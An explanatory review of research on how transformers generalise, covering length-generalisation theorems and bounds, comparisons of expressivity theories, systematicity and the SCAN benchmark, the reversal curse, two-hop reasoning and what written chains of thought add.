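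The conjecture is more a rule of thumb than a theory. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so a task that seems to have no short program may have one that nobody has found. The conjecture also cannot predict how far beyond the training length a network will generalise. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network starts from random parameters that mix many computations chaotically. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) accepts the conjecture's account of the failures but changes the architecture. Its transformers repeat the same layers more times for longer problems, which improved results on tasks such as parity and addition, which repeat a simple RASP-L step.

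### From a conjecture to a theorem

Xinting Huang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture in their 2025 paper *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They defined a *limit transformer*, which accepts inputs of any length. Its position encoding repeats after a fixed number of tokens. Any other effect of position on attention depends only on the distance between tokens and stops beyond a fixed distance. Longer inputs therefore introduce no new kind of positional information.

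A limit transformer also multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length, which prevents the dilution described above. If one token's score is 2 higher than all the others before this scaling, it gets about 95% of the weight in an input of 20 tokens and more than 99.9% in an input of 2,000.

The theorem concerns an ideal learner, which picks the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to some length. If a limit transformer can do the task, then once that length is large enough, the chosen transformer will be correct on inputs of any length. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to find the simplest transformer, and it uses only a sample of the possible inputs.

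Researchers can use C-RASP, a language based on counting, to show that a task qualifies. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare such counts. A transformer can do the same by attending equally to every earlier token, which yields the fraction that meet the condition.

A C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance. At every position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The string is balanced if the result is never negative and ends at zero. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but the result is −1 after the third bracket, so the program rejects it.

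Parity is outside C-RASP because a program can compare counts but cannot test whether a count is odd. It is also awkward for a transformer, perhaps because each additional 1 changes the answer but only slightly changes the fraction of ones. In a string of 200 bits, 100 ones give a fraction of 0.5 and 101 give 0.505, and this gap narrows as the string gets longer.

### How long the training inputs must be

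Huang and colleagues' theorem promises that some training length is enough without saying what it is. Izzo and colleagues calculated a sufficient length for limit transformers with one layer and limited numerical precision. They proved that if two of these transformers differ by at most ε on every input of up to N tokens, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on every input, where N is of the order of

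the larger of 2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, L measures the size of the parameters, Δ is the number of tokens after which the position encoding repeats, s is the number of different tokens, and τ is the distance over which other positional effects act. One transformer can represent the correct rule and the other what the network learned. The proof shows that every long input has a short counterpart with nearly the same mix of tokens receiving attention, so each transformer processes the two inputs in nearly the same way.

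The formula indicates which properties of a task call for longer training inputs, but the lengths it gives are far too large to use as a guide. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term alone is 2^32, or about 4 billion tokens. This length is sufficient but not always necessary, so a network may generalise from much shorter inputs. Izzo and colleagues also give a bound for two layers, which assumes unlimited precision and grows with the size of the parameters.

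In March 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that no general formula of this kind exists for C-RASP programs with two or more layers of counting. They assumed a very favourable case, in which the learner is given the correct answer for every string up to length N and a limit on the size of the correct program. For each size limit, some finite N is enough to tell all the different programs apart. But no algorithm can calculate such an N from the size limit, because the required length grows faster than any computable function.

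The proof relies on equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, Yang and colleagues can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve the equation. For example, the program might require the number of x's times the number of y's to equal the number of z's. If N were computable, one could test every string up to length N to find out whether the program accepts any string, and so whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations.

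This result is a worst case over all programs of a given size, so a model may still generalise from short inputs on a particular task. It also assumes that attention becomes more precise as inputs get longer, whereas precision on real hardware is fixed. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues did find a computable bound. Training on all strings up to a length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and in the worst case strings of exponential length are necessary.

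### A few long examples or many short ones

Real training uses a sample of inputs, so the number of examples matters as well as their length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn studied both in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026). They considered fixed-precision transformers without position encodings and assumed that some transformer of this kind could do the task perfectly. Their ideal learner tries random parameters until it finds a set that fits all the training examples, which are random strings of up to K tokens.

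Comparing the learned transformer with the correct one amounts to following a machine that passes through at most C stages and never goes back. With s equally likely tokens, each new token moves the machine on with a probability of at least 1/s until it reaches a final stage. The error on longer strings is then at most

A ÷ (N × a(K))

where N is now the number of training examples, a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries with a 1/s chance each, and A depends on the size of the transformers, the number of different tokens and the confidence required.

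Suppose there are two tokens and C is 10. For strings of 10 tokens, a(K) is 1/1,024, because every token has to move the machine on. For strings of 20 tokens, it is about 59%, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Doubling the length again, to 40, reduces the number of examples by a factor of only 1.7, so the total number of tokens needed rises. In general, the reduction in examples can be exponential in C up to a length of roughly s × C, and there is no guarantee for lengths below C.

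Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary transformers with conventional training. One task was to tell whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them only about three times in a million, but one of 75 letters does about 92% of the time, so the answer is almost never "yes" for short strings. In tests on strings five times as long as those in training, networks trained on longer strings needed far fewer examples. The theory explains the shape of this trade-off but not the actual numbers, because its constants become enormous at ordinary numerical precision.

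### Testing the theories

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared C-RASP and six other theories with experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. The star-free theory assumes that each attention mechanism selects a single position. AC⁰ and TC⁰ model transformers as logic circuits of fixed depth, and only TC⁰ circuits have gates that take a majority vote. MPC treats the tokens as computers that exchange messages, while BAPO assumes a limit on how much information can pass from the beginning of an input to the rest. According to the sensitivity theory, a task is hard to learn if changing a single bit of the input often changes the answer.

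The 19 tasks include parity and majority voting, looking up an item by its position, binary addition, bracket matching, chains of look-ups, and finding paths in graphs. The researchers worked out whether each theory implied that a task was easy or hard, then ran three lines of experiments:

- They trained small transformers on inputs of one size, up to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size.
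- They trained transformers on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using nine position encodings and three network sizes.
- They gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off and sizes up to 128.

A task counted as easy if at least one network or model scored 90% or more, with scores on most tasks adjusted for guessing. In the length experiment, the same network had to reach 90% at every size. The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. It leaves out the sensitivity theory, which applies to only nine of the tasks, and adds a trivial prediction for comparison.

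| Theory | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| "Every task is hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best of the six theories in every experiment. On longer inputs, it was the only one to beat the trivial prediction, which is reasonably good evidence that it captures something about length generalisation. None of the theories beat the trivial prediction for pretrained models.

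One of C-RASP's three wrong predictions about longer inputs concerned the induction head. C-RASP cannot express a search for a particular token, so it predicts that the task is hard, but transformers generalised to size 256 in five of the 27 combinations of encoding and network size. This result fits RASP-L better, since RASP-L does include induction heads. The other two wrong predictions concerned bracket tasks with limited nesting. C-RASP predicts that these are easy, but no network generalised to size 256 on them.

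The choice of position encoding made a large difference, and no single one worked for every task. For one type of bracket with unlimited nesting, only a network with no position encoding succeeded, and only in one of five training runs. A task can therefore be rated "easy" even if most training runs fail.

On parity, the networks got just 50% to 59% of their *training* examples right, even with strings of only eight bits and 65,536 training examples. There are only 256 such strings, so a network could in principle have memorised the answers. This suggests that training failed to find a solution that the network could have represented, a cause of failure that most of the theories leave out. The networks also failed at binary addition beyond small sizes, but their results improved with more data and varied widely between runs, which also suggests a problem with learning.

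The only tasks the pretrained models solved at the largest size were checking whether every bit (or any bit) was 1 and checking whether a graph contained a given connection. They failed at majority voting and at looking up an item by position, both of which small transformers had learned. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenisation, training data and the training process all play a part, and the theories cover none of these. GPT-5 (August 2025) was the only model the team also ran with reasoning switched on. It then solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but still failed at some, including binary addition.

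## New combinations of familiar parts

Even a problem no longer than the training examples can combine their parts in a new way. Decades before language models existed, philosophers and psychologists were arguing over whether neural networks could solve such problems.

### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this property of thought *systematicity* and built an argument on it, which runs roughly as follows:

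1. Human thought is systematic. The ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, consist of symbols in a certain arrangement, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. Fodor called such a system a language of thought.
3. Neural networks have no such structure. Their units excite and inhibit one another, but no unit is part of another in the way that "Mary" is part of "Mary loves John". An engineer could just as easily wire a network to represent only one of the two sentences.
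4. Neural networks therefore do not explain systematicity, unless they do so by implementing a language of thought.

*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes this as a dilemma for supporters of neural networks. Either networks cannot explain systematicity, which makes them inadequate as a theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought, which means they are not an alternative to one. Because the argument is about explanation, a network that handles new combinations does not refute it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network had implemented a symbol system.

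Some critics rejected the third premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already tried many times to put structured representations into networks. One method, which Paul Smolensky published in 1990, gives each role in a sentence its own direction, such as (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved. To represent "John loves Mary", the network multiplies the list of numbers for John by the lover direction and the list for Mary by the loved direction, then adds the results. Multiplying this sum by the lover direction gives back John exactly, because the two directions are at right angles. If they were only 60 degrees apart, the network would get John plus half of Mary.

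Other critics replied that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Symbols also may not explain systematicity any better, since a programmer could easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". The dispute was not clearly resolved. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether the networks offered in reply met the challenge.

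### Learning to jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark for this question. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct response to "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The commands use only 13 words, and a learner that knows what each word does can carry out every command.

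Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. They tried 180 versions and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of the best version on each split.

| Division | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
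| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks were trained on "run", "run twice" and "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also appeared alongside other actions in the answers to commands such as "walk left", while JUMP had appeared only on its own.

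The networks' internal representations show the same difference. The cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In one network, the cosine between "run" and its nearest neighbour, "look", was 0.73, while the cosine between "jump" and its nearest neighbour was only 0.15. The network had not learned that jumping is similar to running, so it did not apply what it had learned about "run" to "jump".

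It is debatable whether the network should have generalized to "jump", since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" combines with other words as "run" does. Lake and Baroni only suspected that people would find the task easy. They therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Adding eight raised accuracy on the remaining combinations to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many more examples than someone who had grasped the rule would.

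A network could score highly without grasping the rule. One that did well on the "turn left" test could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so success on it may prove little. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

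### Practice at combining

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of the network. Their method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, trains a standard transformer on many small tasks called episodes. For each episode, a program generates a grammar that determines what a few words mean. One word might stand for a red circle, and another might mean "repeat three times". The transformer receives some worked examples and a new instruction as a single input, and has to carry out the instruction.

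The meanings change from one episode to the next, so memorising them does not help. The transformer can do well only by working out the meanings from the examples in that episode and combining them. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the transformer's parameters and tested it on grammars it had not seen.

Twenty-five people took the same test, studying 14 examples in an invented language and then responding to 10 new instructions with rows of coloured circles. They answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the transformer did so 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities. On answers longer than any in the examples, the people were correct 72.5% of the time and the transformer 77.8%. The best of ten trained transformers got everything right when it always chose its most probable answer.

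The transformer also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle even when the word was an operation like "repeat". But Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training targets, at about the rate people made them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the transformer and people reason alike. Its accuracy on new grammars is more impressive, because the training data could not have included those answers.

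Each episode for SCAN shuffled the meanings of the words, so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in another. The error rate fell below 1% on the "jump" test but was 100% on the length test. The method also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas.

This contrast makes sense given the training distribution. Every episode required the transformer to use a word after seeing only a few examples of it, so the "jump" test was no longer out-of-distribution in that respect. The episodes gave no practice with longer outputs or new sentence structures. Reinforcement learning on combined skills extends the training distribution in a similar way.

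The results show that a network can become systematic through training, without built-in symbols. This weakens the suggestion that systematicity has to be part of the mind's basic design. It does not settle the dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the trained transformer may have learned to implement something like a symbol system.

### Fragments of a multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on long multiplication and two other kinds of problem that require many steps. They represented each solution as a *computation graph*, in which each value is a point with arrows leading to it from the values used to calculate it. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then calculates 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which is written before the 3 to give 343. The depth of the graph is the length of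 the longest chain of arrows from the original digits. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider, but each step is still an operation on small numbers.

When the models had to solve multiplication problems without any examples, their accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to almost zero on the largest, which were five-digit by five-digit. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and about 4% of four-digit by four-digit ones.

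The team then trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same thing happened when the team trained it to write out every step, and in two much longer training runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000.

Part of an answer can be right without the model having done the whole calculation. The last digit of 487 × 356 depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, so it must be 2. The first digit must be 1, because any number in the 400s multiplied by any number in the 300s gives a result between 120,000 and 199,101. Dziri and colleagues measured such shortcuts by their *relative information gain*:

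(H(Y) − H(Y given X)) ÷ H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer, X is some part of the input, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. It is 1, for example, when Y is the last digit of a product and X is the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. The models tended to get right the digits that this measure predicted they would.

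The team also looked for evidence that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training. For each intermediate value in a model's written solution, they checked whether the entire calculation leading up to it appeared in the training data. These fragments were much more common in the training data when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. In one set of four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems outside the training range, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working with at least one error. The model must have got many of those answers some other way, perhaps by remembering products from its original training.

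This is good evidence that the models relied partly on memory, but it doesn't show that they relied on memory alone. Common fragments may also be easy, such as multiplication by 0 or 1, and a model with a rough general procedure would do better on those too. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal activity, so they could establish only a correlation.

They ran their tests between January and May 2023, before there were reasoning models. A current model with access to Python, which handles whole numbers of any size, only needs to copy the digits correctly into a program and run it. Without tools, a model's accuracy depends largely on whether it can write out its working. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 one-digit multiplications and some addition, which fits easily into a reasoning model's chain of thought, so GPT-4's 4% provides little evidence about such models.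 Longer calculations can still go wrong. In the experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, GPT-5 failed at adding long binary numbers even with reasoning switched on, and long multiplication includes many additions.

### Facts that work in one direction

Some combinations fail because of the way a model stores facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could often supply the description when given the name, but they almost never produced the name when given the description. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that the correct name was then no more probable than a random one.

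Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it might name Tom Cruise's mother correctly but fail to name her son when asked about her.

The asymmetry comes largely from next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but does not directly raise that of A after B, because the model never has to predict A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one version of the reversal task, Llama, which predicts the next token, scored 0%, while GLM, which learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, scored about 80%.

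In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This greatly improved results on reversal tasks with the same amount of computation as ordinary training. They argue that more data alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a training set as large as the internet, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction.

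The reversal curse is closer to missing knowledge than to a logical error. Models can usually reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the difficulty is retrieving the fact from their parameters. The results for GPT-4 are also old, and a current model with a search tool can look up the statement and reverse it.

### Two facts in one step

To give the birth year of the author of *1984*, a model has to find the author, George Orwell, and then find his birth year, 1903. Researchers call this *two-hop reasoning*. A model that knows both facts may still fail to answer the question if it doesn't write down Orwell's name first.

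Boshi Wang and colleagues studied the problem with small transformers in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained the networks from scratch on invented facts and many two-hop questions with their answers. All the facts appeared individually in training, but the team kept some of them out of every two-hop training question. Long after memorising the training data, the networks learned to answer new two-hop questions about facts that had occurred in other two-hop questions, much as Nanda's network eventually learned modular addition. They still failed on questions that used the held-out facts, even though they had memorised those facts individually.

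The order of the layers explains this. When a trained network answered a two-hop question, its early layers looked up the first fact and its later layers looked up the second. In the Orwell example, the early layers would find the author and pass "George Orwell" to the later layers, which would then have to find the birth year. The signal passes through each layer only once before the network produces a token, so the later layers cannot send the name back to the early layers for another search.

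The birth year must therefore be in the later layers. But a network can answer the simple question "When was George Orwell born?" using its early layers, so training puts a copy of the fact in the later layers only if the fact is the second hop in some two-hop question. A fact that the team held back from such questions stays in the early layers, which have already run by the time the name is available.

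Two results support this account. When the researchers made early and later layers share the same parameters, so that a fact stored once was available at both stages, the networks did better on the facts held back. The networks could also compare two such facts, such as which of two people was older, because the early layers can look up both at once. Writing "George Orwell" as an intermediate step also avoids the problem, since the name then enters the network as a new token and passes through the early layers.

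A large language model's training data probably mentions Orwell's birth in many contexts, and the model may store copies of the fact in several layers. But models that can recall both facts often fail to combine them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two-hop questions, keeping only questions whose two parts a model had answered correctly on their own. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, still got 78% of them wrong, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is more than four times as large, got 60% wrong.

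### Predicting errors from angles

Lu and colleagues wanted to predict which combinations a model would get wrong without testing those combinations. A language model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in the lists it passes between layers, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. In principle, a model can still separate the concepts perfectly if only a few are active at once, but Lu and colleagues suggest that in practice the separation is imperfect, so concepts with similar directions interfere with each other. The same interference occurs in Smolensky's method when the roles are not at right angles, so that looking up John also brings back part of Mary.

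To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, they ask it for the author and, separately, for George Orwell's birth year. They record the list of numbers at the last token of each question in one of the middle layers. From each list they subtract the average for similar questions, because otherwise features such as the topic or the form of the prompt dominate the angle. They then calculate the *compositional interference*:

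the largest value, over the directions i, of (1/n) × the sum of |cos(i, j)| over the other directions j

where n is the number of directions. With just two, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.6 gives an interference of 0.3, and right angles give 0.

The team ranked the two-hop questions from highest to lowest interference and measured how consistently failures came near the top. Their score is roughly the share of failures among the questions ranked so far, averaged down the list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the model's overall failure rate.

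| Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The improvement is modest. For Llama, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21, so interference accounts for only about 4% of the variation between right and wrong answers. Developers could use the method to decide which combinations to test first, but it does not reliably predict whether a model will fail on a particular question.

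The method also worked for facts in other languages, where the researchers treated the fact and the language as the parts to combine. In tests of two more models in ten languages each, it beat a random ranking in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception was Qwen in Chinese, possibly because Qwen learned many facts directly from Chinese text rather than by combining an English fact with the Chinese language.

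Interference could simply reflect how often concepts appeared in training, so Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers on SCAN, where they could count every word. In 11 of 13 set-ups, interference was more closely related to errors than either how often the words appeared or how often they appeared together. The team then compared 75 networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If the data alone determined the angles, a network's own angles would predict its errors no better than another network's would. On average, a network's own angles ranked about 42nd of 75, from worst to best, at predicting its errors. Chance would put them 38th, so the advantage was small, though statistically significant.

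The method depends heavily on subtracting the right averages. Without that step, the score for Llama fell to 0.778, slightly worse than random. The evidence is also correlational, so the angles may accompany the errors without causing them. Outsiders cannot use the method on most commercial models, because it requires access to a model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues suggest that interference may accumulate over a reasoning model's chain of thought, but they did not test any reasoning models.

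## What writing out the steps changes

Writing out an intermediate step helps a model answer a question that combines two facts. If it writes "George Orwell" before giving his birth year, for example, it can use its early layers a second time. A transformer probably can't solve some problems with long chains of dependent steps unless it writes the steps out, however it is trained.

### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

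Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps. Swapping the first and second cups, then the second and third, turns ABCDE into BACDE and then into BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement.

A person would go through the list one swap at a time. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at the same time. It could merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merge neighbouring rearrangements in the same way until one is left. Eight swaps take three rounds of merging, and 1,000 swaps take ten. This is much quicker, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

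One of the theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested defines the limit precisely in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that logic circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Each gate in these circuits computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote and can take any number of inputs. A longer problem may use more gates (up to some fixed power of its length) but not more layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on the pair's earlier proof that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on such transformers place them within this class.

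Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits may add layers in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, as the merging method does. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no single transformer can track five cups through lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps. A TC⁰ circuit can track four cups or fewer.

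This limit implies little about lists of ordinary length. Doubling the length of a list adds only one round of merging, so a model with dozens of layers could in principle have parameters that let it track very long lists. A network can also fail to learn a task that is in TC⁰. Parity is one such task, and the networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained failed to learn it even for eight bits.

### How written steps lift the limit

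A transformer can track the cups easily if it writes the arrangement after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so one pass through the layers can easily compute it. For 1,000 swaps, the model runs 1,000 passes in sequence, each starting from the result of the last.

Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that written steps let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem they probably could not solve otherwise. The two researchers then worked out in general what different numbers of steps add to the problems transformers can solve, for an input of n tokens.

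| Steps written | Steps when n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | At most problems that need working memory in proportion to log n |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

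The second row adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

Their proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each of the machine's steps, the transformer writes a token recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, then looks up the last symbol written there. The construction requires an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, so training may not find them. Running the million steps in the last row would also take a lot of computation.

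### Taking the steps away again

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, study what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. They prove that if a model's chain is replaced by text that does not depend on the chain's contents, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This holds for every transformer, including one trained by reinforcement learning, because the replacement and the final pass together still have a fixed depth.

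Their main test is a version of the cup problem. Each token in a list is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the answer is the combined effect of the whole list. For long enough lists, the ceiling here is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers that wrote the running result after every token solved lists of 8 to 128 tokens perfectly. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers trained without a chain handled short lists, and deeper ones handled longer lists before failing.

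He and colleagues also erased the chains written by open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the models needed the steps, since nobody knows the ceiling for these problems and a finished chain often states the answer. When the team kept only the beginning of a chain, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, probably for the same reason, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain.

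These results are compatible with a 2024 experiment at New York University, in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites the experiment as a reason to doubt that the words matter. Dots give a transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no result from one pass to the next. They can therefore help with problems below the fixed-depth limit, but the theorem by He and colleagues shows that they can't solve the cup problem.

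### The "mirage" experiments

A model that can write out its steps still has to learn the right ones. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chains of thought mostly reproduce patterns from the training data. To control that data completely, they trained transformers from scratch on an artificial task.

The task uses strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical problem is a string followed by two operations, and the network writes the intermediate string before its answer. For "APPL F1 F2" it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

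The researchers first changed the task. A response counted as correct only if both the intermediate string and the answer were right.

| Test | Example of training | Example of test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Both operations new | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

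A network trained only on F1 has no information about what F2 does, much as Marcus's network had none about odd numbers, so the last two rows provide no evidence about reasoning.

The new combination is a fairer test. In another version, Zhao and colleagues trained the network on F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 and tested it on F1 F1. The intermediate string was right every time, but the answer was right in only 0.01% of cases. For example, the network correctly turned APPL into NCCY, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and produced CCYN instead of APPL. In training, F2 had always followed an initial F1, so applying F2 second was a shortcut that never failed. The few right answers were coincidences on strings such as ANAN, for which F1 and F2 give the same result. There are 26 of these among the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.01%.

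Networks trained only on four-letter strings got every answer right at that length but none at two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters to keep their chains at the familiar length. Packing the training text into blocks that exposed the network to a range of lengths improved the results, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that variety in training lengths matters.

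To test changes of format, the team inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. They also ran this test on two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after training them further on the letter task. Changing 5% of the tokens reduced accuracy from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA and to 10% for Qwen. Some of these edits alter the problem itself, for example by deleting a letter from the string, so the drop overstates how sensitive the models are to format alone.

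Zhao and colleagues also found that the failures on new operations were easy to repair. A network could handle an unseen kind of example after further training in which only about 0.015% of the examples were of that kind. They interpret this as widening the training distribution rather than teaching the network to reason. The result also suggests that the networks could already carry out the operations and lacked only evidence about which rule to follow.

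### A guarantee from familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic result. They consider a model that has seen examples of every kind of step but never the whole chain, and prove that

risk on the new chain ≤ (B × k ÷ ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here T is the number of steps, counting the answer as the last, and k is the number of tokens in each. R₁ is the model's average loss on the first step, R₂ its average loss on the second, and so on, given that all preceding steps are correct. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, capped at B.

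The proof follows the first mistake in a chain. All the steps before it are correct, and R₁ to R_T measure the loss on steps that follow a correct history. If the model's most probable token is wrong, it gave the right token a probability of at most a half, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2. Averaged over k tokens, the loss on a wrong step is therefore at least (ln 2)/k, so the chance of a mistake at step i is at most k × Rᵢ ÷ ln 2. The chance of any mistake in the chain is at most the sum of these bounds, and the loss from a wrong answer is at most B. For example, if every step has a 1% chance of error after a correct history, a nine-step chain will fail at most 9% of the time.

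The model has to learn the steps from a limited number of examples, which adds a term of order k√(T/n) to the bound, where n is the number of examples for each step. A chain four times as long only doubles this term, because the same network learns from all the steps together. The sum of the risks can still grow in proportion to T.

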